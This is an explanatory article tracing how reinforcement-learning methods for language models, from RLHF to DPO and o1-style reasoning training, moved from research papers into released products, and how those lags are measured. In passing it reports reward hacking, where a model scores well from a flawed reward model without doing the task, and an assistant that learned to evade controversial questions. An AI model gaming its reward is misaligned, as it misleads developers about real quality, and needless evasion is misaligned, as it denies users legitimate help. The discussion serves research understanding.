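# How reinforcement-learning methods move from research into released AI models

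## Reinforcement learning in language models, and how a lag is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for them, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. It is a large part of how a program that continues text becomes one that answers questions, writes software and solves mathematical problems. A new RL method starts in a research paper or a company's internal experiment, and reaches the public when someone releases a model trained with it. That can happen the same day or several years later. The delay is hard to measure because companies announce their releases but disclose much less about the work that led to them.

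### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers begin by running large amounts of text through the model and adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in that model's training data. After this stage the model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

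Everything after the initial training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. SFT works the same way as the initial training but uses different text. It requires good example answers, whereas RL needs only a way to score the answers the model generates.

The order and weight of these stages have changed a good deal. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022, which had a single pipeline: SFT, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then RL against that reward model. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, alternated rounds of SFT and RL and relied mainly on large-scale RL. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for mathematics, code and other domains, each with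 its own RL, and merging them into one model. DeepSeek V4 drew on more than ten such specialists. The RL stage of a current model can therefore consist of a dozen different training runs, and a method may have been used in only one of them.

### One arithmetic problem, one RL step

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, uses a problem that a program can check: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77. In training, the model attempts the problem several times, and each complete attempt is a rollout. Suppose it produces these four:

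| Rollout | Final answer | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight primes and adds them correctly | 77 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Counts 9 as a prime | 86 | 0 | −0.25 |

A short program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out also scores 1.

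Next comes the update. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give the standard rule, the policy gradient, which for a single score at the end of a rollout reads:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (R − b) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the average score that the developer wants to raise, and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) for the probability that the model gives to token aₜ after the text so far, sₜ. R is the rollout's score and b is a baseline, here the average of the four scores, 0.25. The difference R − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, calculates the baseline from rollouts on the same prompt.

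A toy model with one parameter shows roughly how large the change is. The parameter θ sets the chance p of a right answer through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training starts from p = 0.25, where θ is about −1.10. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.75 for a right answer and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one. Multiplying each slope by its advantage and averaging over the four rollouts gives (0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25)/4, or about 0.19. A step of that size moves θ to −0.91 and raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to about 29%. Real training spreads much smaller steps over billions of parameters and repeats the same problems many times. Lambert mentions hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few data points, compared with one or two in SFT.

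If all four rollouts had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. This kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which fits Lambert's observation that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. This requirement also complicates measuring the lag, because a published method may go unused for years while models are too weak for it, even if engineers read the paper right away.

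When RL works, its effect is large. Liu and colleagues compare Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, before and after training by RL alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 32.2 to 65.8. They also note that researchers still disagree about how much such training adds new abilities and how much it helps the model use the abilities it gained in its initial training more reliably.

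### Where the score comes from

Most chatbot requests have no single correct answer to check against. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful. For such prompts, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices. The reward model can then score any new answer. Its scores only approximate what people like, so RL will also reinforce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. In early RLHF systems, for example, answers grew longer for marginal gains in preference rankings.

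Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For the primes problem, the program compares the model's answer with 77. For code, it usually runs a set of tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Many set-ups give a score of 1 only if every test passes, while others give partial credit. The rest of the step, from rollouts to update, is much the same as in RLHF. People still use their judgement, but earlier, when they pick the problems and write the tests. Most reasoning models are trained with both RLHF and RLVR.

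Distillation can also pass behaviour that RL produced in one model to another that never went through that RL. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, a developer collects the teacher's solutions and uses them as examples for SFT; the OpenThoughts dataset of June 2025 consists of 1.2 million such examples from QwQ-32B. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, together with specialised internal models and models from third parties. The teacher may also be a model that its developer never releases. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back their largest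 models and distil them into the cheaper ones they sell.

### Four intervals

The publication lag is the time from a method's first public paper to the first released model documented to use it. The private lag runs from a result inside a company to the release of a model with that capability. The imitation lag runs from one developer's release to a comparable release by another. A safety hold is a period in which a developer delays training or release because it judges its safeguards insufficient. All four can be read off one invented timeline:

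| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | A university group publishes a paper on a new RL method |
| 1 March 2025 | Company A finds that a model it trained with the method solves problems its earlier models could not |
| 1 June 2025 | A stops work on the release because its safeguards against misuse are too weak |
| 1 August 2025 | A has better safeguards and resumes |
| 1 October 2025 | A releases the model, with a report that names the method |
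| 1 February 2026 | Company B releases a model of about the same ability |

The publication lag is 21 months, the private lag seven, the safety hold two and the imitation lag four. These figures cannot be meaningfully added, because the hold is part of the private lag, which is part of the publication lag. Subtracting them is also risky, because if A's engineers spent June and July on other work that the release needed anyway, the model would not have come out in August without the hold.

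Whether two models are "comparable" is usually judged by a capability score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) behind closed ones at about 4.4 months, based on a fit to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The research institute Epoch AI finds a lag of four months on its own index. Both figures are averages between two groups of models, whereas an imitation lag, strictly defined, is the time between two particular releases. They also don't show that one company imitated another, since two companies can develop the same ability independently.

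### Why the evidence is uneven

If Company A had kept its method secret and B's report had named the method, the first documented use would move to February 2026 and the publication lag would grow from 21 months to 25, even though A's adoption date had not changed. Real records often have this problem. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to predict the next token and then applied RLHF, but it withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety. Three and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a few general sentences on training models to reason through reinforcement learning and names no algorithm.

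Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop may not mean that companies disclosed less, because the team also replaced 55 of the indicators, tightened others and added new companies.

The objection is fair for the average but weaker for the items on training stages and objectives, which the team left largely unchanged. About half of the companies met those items, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven of the 13 named the models their own model was derived from, which anyone tracing distillation needs to know.

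Documented adoption therefore comes mostly from open-weight models. Lambert's table of notable reports on reasoning models in 2025 has 26 entries. He marks 24 of these as having open weights, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes a model released with its RL software, the complete recipe and a wide collection of training environments. Most developers release much less, and Mozilla found no full data recipe in any of 16 notable open releases. Lambert also warns that a team may have used a technique and left it out of its paper. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, Lambert and Timbers can record only that the developer does not mention the merging of specialists. A report can establish that a developer used a method by a certain date, but hardly ever that a developer did not use it.

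Even the start date of a publication lag is a choice. Lambert and his co-authors coined the term RLVR in November 2024, in the paper on their model Tülu 3, and counting from then gives a lag of roughly zero. But OpenAI had announced o1-preview two months earlier, and Lambert counts o1 among the first successful uses of this kind of training. Other researchers had been rewarding models for correct answers since 2022, in the "self-taught reasoner" and related methods, and counting from then gives a lag of about two years or more. Both figures are valid, but the first measures the spread of a particular recipe and the second the spread of a general idea, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures.

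Private work leaves even fewer traces. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have disclosed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, for a small set of cybersecurity partners. The known figure for GPT-5, three weeks, covers only the outside evaluator METR's access, and OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) says only that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "appear to have been used internally before public release".

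All these dates are for models that were already fit for use. A private lag starts earlier, with a result that outsiders usually learn about from a leak or a later interview. Leaks and interviews tend to cover results that impressed somebody, and the date they give is often when news spread through the company, which may be weeks after the experiment. New rules may improve this evidence a little. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, though the law gives them wide discretion over what the reports contain.

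A list of adopted methods also leaves out the methods that nobody adopted, and more disclosure would not fix this. If ten papers appear in one month and three of their methods reach released models six months later, the average publication lag is six months, but that average does not show how likely an eleventh paper's method is to be adopted. Lambert names several forerunners of today's reasoning training whose methods did not scale or reduced the model's general ability too much. A table of completed cases will also show adoption speeding up even if nothing has changed, because recent methods can appear in it only if they were adopted quickly. By October 2026, a method published in January 2026 can only have a lag of nine months or less, or none yet.

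Finally, the gap between the end of training and the release date varies. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection for GPT-6 Astra and 3 September as the date it placed the model on the EU market, so some of the training probably took place in the four weeks between those dates. Before releasing GPT-4, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, and "iteration" may well include more training. The release date itself can be unclear when a model is released in stages. Google, for example, may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, and then open it to a small portion of its users, and any of these steps could be counted as the release.

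## Learning from human preferences, from a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than five years after the paper that most accounts treat as the start of RLHF. OpenAI staff took part in nearly every step in between, so companies overlooking each other's research can't explain much of the delay. For years they lacked a language model good enough to train. Once they had one, they still needed human judgements reliable enough to train it on, and then a suitable product.

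### Atari games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the game score or any other built-in reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the program using the reward model's scores while the contractors kept judging new clips. Most tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

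Christiano and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human feedback, going back to 2009, and say their own contribution was to scale the approach up. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Their programs beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but the team ran into reward hacking, where a program earns high scores from the reward model without playing well.

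This procedure did not depend on games, but to use it for a chatbot, developers needed a model that could already write passable answers for people to compare, and nobody had one in 2017.

### Turning choices into scores

The 2017 paper used a rule that later RLHF work kept, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

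P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose a child asks why the sea has tides. Answer A is short and clear, answer B is correct but full of jargon, and labellers choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 1 between the scores reproduces that rate, so the reward model can give A a 1 and B a 0, or A 101 and B 100, because only the difference matters.

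To find such scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each choice people made. This loss is 0.69 per comparison if A and B have equal scores. With a gap of 1 it averages 0.58, the lowest loss for any gap on these data.

To limit how far RL could exploit the reward model's errors, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

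R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training, and ρ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm over π's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

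Now add a third answer, C, a string of cheerful nonsense. No labeller has ever compared it with anything, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 3. If the model can give only these three answers, the best mixtures are:

| | A (clear) | B (jargon) | C (nonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Starting model | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% |
| After RL, β = 1 | 39.9% | 58.6% | 1.5% |
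| After RL, β = 0.5 | 55.1% | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| After RL, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty keeps C rare, but it also leaves B more common than A. A weak one lets the model exploit the reward model's mistake, and the resulting behavior can carry over to later models if developers train them on this model's outputs. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. RLVR gives the model less to exploit, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 5* that developers usually set β to zero for single-turn mathematics.

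### Better labels, then broader requests

Ziegler and colleagues experimented with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For simple matters of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the trained model's text 86% of the time. The results for summaries were weaker. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences.

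The team suspected that the problem came from its labelling. Its instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some labellers seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Agreement on the best of four summaries was also poor. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from the researchers' own.

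A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Choosing at random between two summaries would give 50% agreement. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

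Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, which still left the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model at around 65%. The models also did well on news articles, which they had never been trained to summarise. But they could only summarise, and a general assistant needed comparisons on the other tasks people ask for.

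OpenAI got those requests from paying customers and people trying out its models. Its API, the service through which outside developers use its models, received few instruction-like prompts at first, so labellers wrote some. OpenAI used these to train the first InstructGPT models by SFT alone and offered them as a beta from January 2021. Prompts that people typed into the test page for that version then became the main source of training prompts for the next one.

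### What InstructGPT did and found

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022) described the full method, applied to GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team used roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers for SFT. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves reading time because four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs rather than a 175-billion-parameter one, partly because training the larger model could be unstable. Third, the team used the RL algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train the model on 31,000 unlabelled prompts, applying the drift penalty at every token.

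Accounts of the paper often conflate two of its results. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The well-known figure of 85%, give or take three points, is how often they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3 also got a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions.

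InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and they showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. RL lowered scores on several academic benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of that loss by mixing some of the original next-token training into RL.

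These results could have been inflated, since most of the people judging the models had also supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a separate group of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results also held on prompts written for GPT-3. Neither check shows whether people unlike the contractors would have the same preferences. The paper also came before a dedicated chat product and has little to do with conversation. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward-model data, while 45.6% asked for a piece of text of some kind.

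### When did RLHF reach the public?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published on 27 January, announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on the API after more than a year in beta. Fortune (2022) reported that customers could still choose the original GPT-3. The announcement credits RLHF and calls the change the first use of the company's alignment research in its product, so the publication lag appears to have ended in January 2022.

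That is doubtful because, according to a footnote, the models on the API used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the research. OpenAI's later index of its models listed this method as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only a later model in the series, text-davinci-003, was listed as trained with PPO against a reward model, and it came out in November 2022, within days of ChatGPT. Until then, many outside researchers had attributed odd behaviour in the earlier models to RLHF. They may have been partly right by accident, because the top-rated answers came from a mixture of previous models. If some of those were trained with RLHF, its effects could have passed to the API's default models by distillation.

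ChatGPT is the safer end date. It is also the release through which most people heard of the method, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The table gives the lag in months from each of the four papers to each end date.

| Starting point | To the new API default, January 2022 | To ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | 55 | 65 |
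| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | 28 | 38 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | 16 | 26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | −2 | 8 |

The 65 months cover the move from controlling simulated robots to answering questions. The longest gap between papers, 27 months, came before OpenAI had published any RLHF results on a language model. The eight months in the last row cover only the move from a finished recipe to a chat product. That eight-month figure is a much closer comparison for predicting how long a new refinement of an existing recipe will take.

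### Constitutional AI replaces some of the labellers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic aimed to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain language and replaced the human judgements of harm with those of a model applying the principles.

The first stage produces examples for SFT. In the paper's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The developers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer and rewrite it, and the new version advises against the break-in. They can repeat this with different principles before training on the final text. In the second stage, the model generates two answers to a harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices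 to train a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, and then run RL as before. The preference model still learns about helpfulness from human labels.

This addressed a side effect of Anthropic's earlier RLHF. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to avoid controversial questions, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. Crowdworkers rated the new models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels of harm. However, Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and this instruction favoured a method designed to avoid evasion.

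The paper appeared in December 2022, and Anthropic released Claude three months later, in March 2023. By then the company had the helpful RLHF model, the human labels and the collection of harmful prompts that the method starts from.

### Direct Preference Optimization removes the RL loop

The other change came from a university. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model and no RL. Their derivation starts from the formula for the best possible model under the drift penalty and solves it for the score:

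r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too many to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. For a comparison that A won, the remaining loss is:

L = −log σ( β log[π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, π and ρ are identical, the bracket is zero and the predicted preference is 50%. With β = 0.5 in the tides example, training raises A and lowers B until the bracket equals 1 and the prediction matches the labellers' 73%. A is then about 1.85 times as likely as B, the same ratio as in the RLHF table. The false score for C never enters the calculation, since there is no reward model to produce it. On the other hand, these comparisons contain nothing that fixes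 C's share either.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore replaces RL while aiming at the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, but they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it was unclear how well it would work in much larger ones. DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which earlier work suggested could be a weakness. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred a model trained with continually refreshed comparisons over one trained on a fixed set 71% of the time.

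Other groups adopted DPO at different speeds. Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it, in October 2023, five months after the paper. Mistral followed in December with Mixtral Instruct. Meta's Llama 3, which Lambert and Timbers date to July 2024, came 14 months after the paper. Meta replaced the RL step with DPO but kept much of the earlier process. It ran six rounds, using the best models from each round to collect new comparisons for the next, and it still used a reward model to filter candidate answers.

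### Do simplicity and shared ownership shorten the lag?

RLHF took 65 months to go from paper to released model, compared with five for DPO and three for Constitutional AI. These cases give only limited support to the idea that a method spreads quickly if it is simple or if its inventors also own the product. OpenAI staff co-wrote the 2017 paper and the company owned the eventual product, yet RLHF was the slowest of the three. Constitutional AI was the fastest, even though it is more complicated than the method it modified, because it adds a critique stage at the start and still ends with RL.

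The lag is also harder to interpret when one company controls both the paper and the product, because it can choose which comes out first. The InstructGPT paper appeared about five weeks after OpenAI had changed its default models. The three-month lag for Claude is the time between two announcements whose timing Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic's private lag could be considerably longer.

The lag between the DPO paper and a released model trained with DPO ranged from five to 14 months, depending on the developer. Release schedules probably explain part of that range. The paper came out only two months before Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, most likely too late for Meta to replace the rejection sampling and PPO it used to train the model. Meta's first real opportunity to use DPO was the next generation of Llama. DPO's simplicity may have affected who could adopt it more than how soon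 they did, because a small team can run it on a public set of comparisons without building an RL system.

Both later methods also came after the hard parts were done. They could build on instruction-following models and established ways of collecting comparisons, and ChatGPT had shown that people would use the result. Their gaps of three and five months are not dramatically shorter than InstructGPT's eight months from paper to chatbot, and three cases are too few to separate the causes.

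The best evidence that simplicity helps a method reach released models comes from comparing OpenAI's own models. Its default models of January 2022 used the same human feedback data as the models in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI made the version trained by plain supervised fine-tuning the default about ten months before it released a model that its index lists as trained with PPO. OpenAI didn't explain the choice, so the reason could have been cost, reliability or the quality of the answers.

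## Results known inside a company before release

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper within weeks of moving its customers to the new models. By contrast, news of its next large use of reinforcement learning leaked in November 2023, almost ten months before OpenAI released a model. OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm in the announcement.

### From Q* to o1

The basic idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning was already public in March 2022, when Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). Their model wrote out its reasoning before answering each question, and they kept only the attempts that reached the right answer. For questions it got wrong, they showed it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the original model on the collected reasoning and repeated the cycle. On a test of common-sense questions,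 their 6-billion-parameter model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

OpenAI published a related result in May 2023 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and the team trained a reward model on the labels. When this reward model picked one solution out of many for the same problem, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The team used the reward model's scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the work did not yet involve reinforcement learning.

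Six months later, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a powerful discovery shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The project was called Q*, according to *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023). One of Reuters' sources said the system solved mathematics problems at a grade-school level and made researchers optimistic about what would follow. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project had a new code name, Strawberry. Other outlets later identified Strawberry with o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024.

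Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside the companies, counts this as ten months of secrecy in *How useful is the information you get*. His count is reasonable for the method, but it isn't a private lag in the strict sense, because in November 2023 people could already use a model with the ability reported for Q*. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school math problems eight months earlier. The researchers were presumably excited by how Q* had learned to solve such problems and how far the approach might go. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the method first reached the level of o1-preview, so the company may have held that ability for much less than ten months. The first promising experiment, though, may have come well before the letter.

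### What o1 added

Earlier models could write out intermediate steps when prompted. With o1, OpenAI used large-scale RL to make those steps more useful. The model writes a long chain of thought, or working text, before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one fails. Its accuracy rose steadily with more RL. It also rose when the trained model spent longer on each problem, so developers could now improve an answer by using more computation after training.

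On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12% in the main text and 9.3% in an appendix. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. The gains did not extend to some ordinary language tasks, where human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

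The public couldn't yet use the model that scored 74%. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6%. It said it was still working to make the full model as easy to use as its existing ones, and released that model on 5 December, twelve weeks after publishing the score. OpenAI must have run the test before writing the announcement, so it had the result at least twelve weeks before the full model's release.

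*STaR* appeared about 30 months before o1-preview, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* about 15 months before it. OpenAI did not name either as the method behind o1 in its announcement, so neither interval is a documented lag between research and release.

### Five rivals in under six months

OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought and hid the original text, partly for competitive reasons. Rival reasoning models still appeared quickly. The table shows how many months after o1-preview each model appeared and the single-attempt AIME score its developer reported.

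| Developer | Model | Launch | Imitation lag (months) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | 52.5% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 | 50.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | 73.3% (January update) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 79.8% |
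| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 61.3% |

DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI depends on which models are compared and whether the count starts when OpenAI published a score or when it released the model. R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on this test ten weeks after o1-preview's release. R1 was the first DeepSeek model to beat the full o1's 74%, a little over four months after OpenAI published that score but only 46 days after the full o1 became available to the public.

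Judging models by one exam is also unfair to some developers. Anthropic said it had optimised Claude 3.7 Sonnet less for competition problems and more for practical work, so its low score in the table reflects that choice as well as the model's ability. It also matters to users that Google launched a separate experimental model for longer thinking, while Anthropic built it into its main model.

Rivals may have started long before September 2024, so they may have needed more than two to five months to copy what had taken OpenAI ten. The papers from 2022 and 2023 were public, rivals knew from the Q* reports that OpenAI was excited about mathematics, and in February 2024 DeepSeek had published the RL algorithm it later used for R1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about RL on chains of thought. If that's right, the announcement helped them by confirming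 that the approach worked at scale and was worth a large training run. Hiding the text would then have protected OpenAI less than it hoped.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The second case has a much clearer starting date. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants write proofs that are pages long and take experts a long time to grade. AIME answers, by contrast, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them instantly. A model that does well on the AIME may still write proofs full of gaps.

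On 19 July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Willison (2025) reproduces his account in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each proof until they agreed on a score. Wei credited general-purpose RL and more computation per problem. His colleague Noam Brown added that the team had found techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, but gave no details.

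Public models were a long way behind. The testing platform MathArena had just given several of them the same problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, even though MathArena had picked the best of 32 attempts for each answer (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025).

Brown's comments are also rare evidence about timing. He wrote that people at a leading company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues. The delay between insiders learning of the result and the model's release therefore began within days of the announcement. Wei said OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Altman said much the same, as Engadget's *OpenAI's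 experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported. Another researcher, Jerry Tworek, thought a release by the end of 2025 was possible.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, did not match the experimental model's score by itself. It got 16 points under MathArena's procedure. Two outside researchers, Huang and Yang, soon got five correct solutions from GPT-5 by having it repeatedly check each draft proof for gaps and rewrite it until the proof passed several checks in a row. The same procedure also got five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public before the contest. So part of the gap between the experimental model and the products came from how much work each did on a problem, and outsiders could add some of that work with their own procedures.

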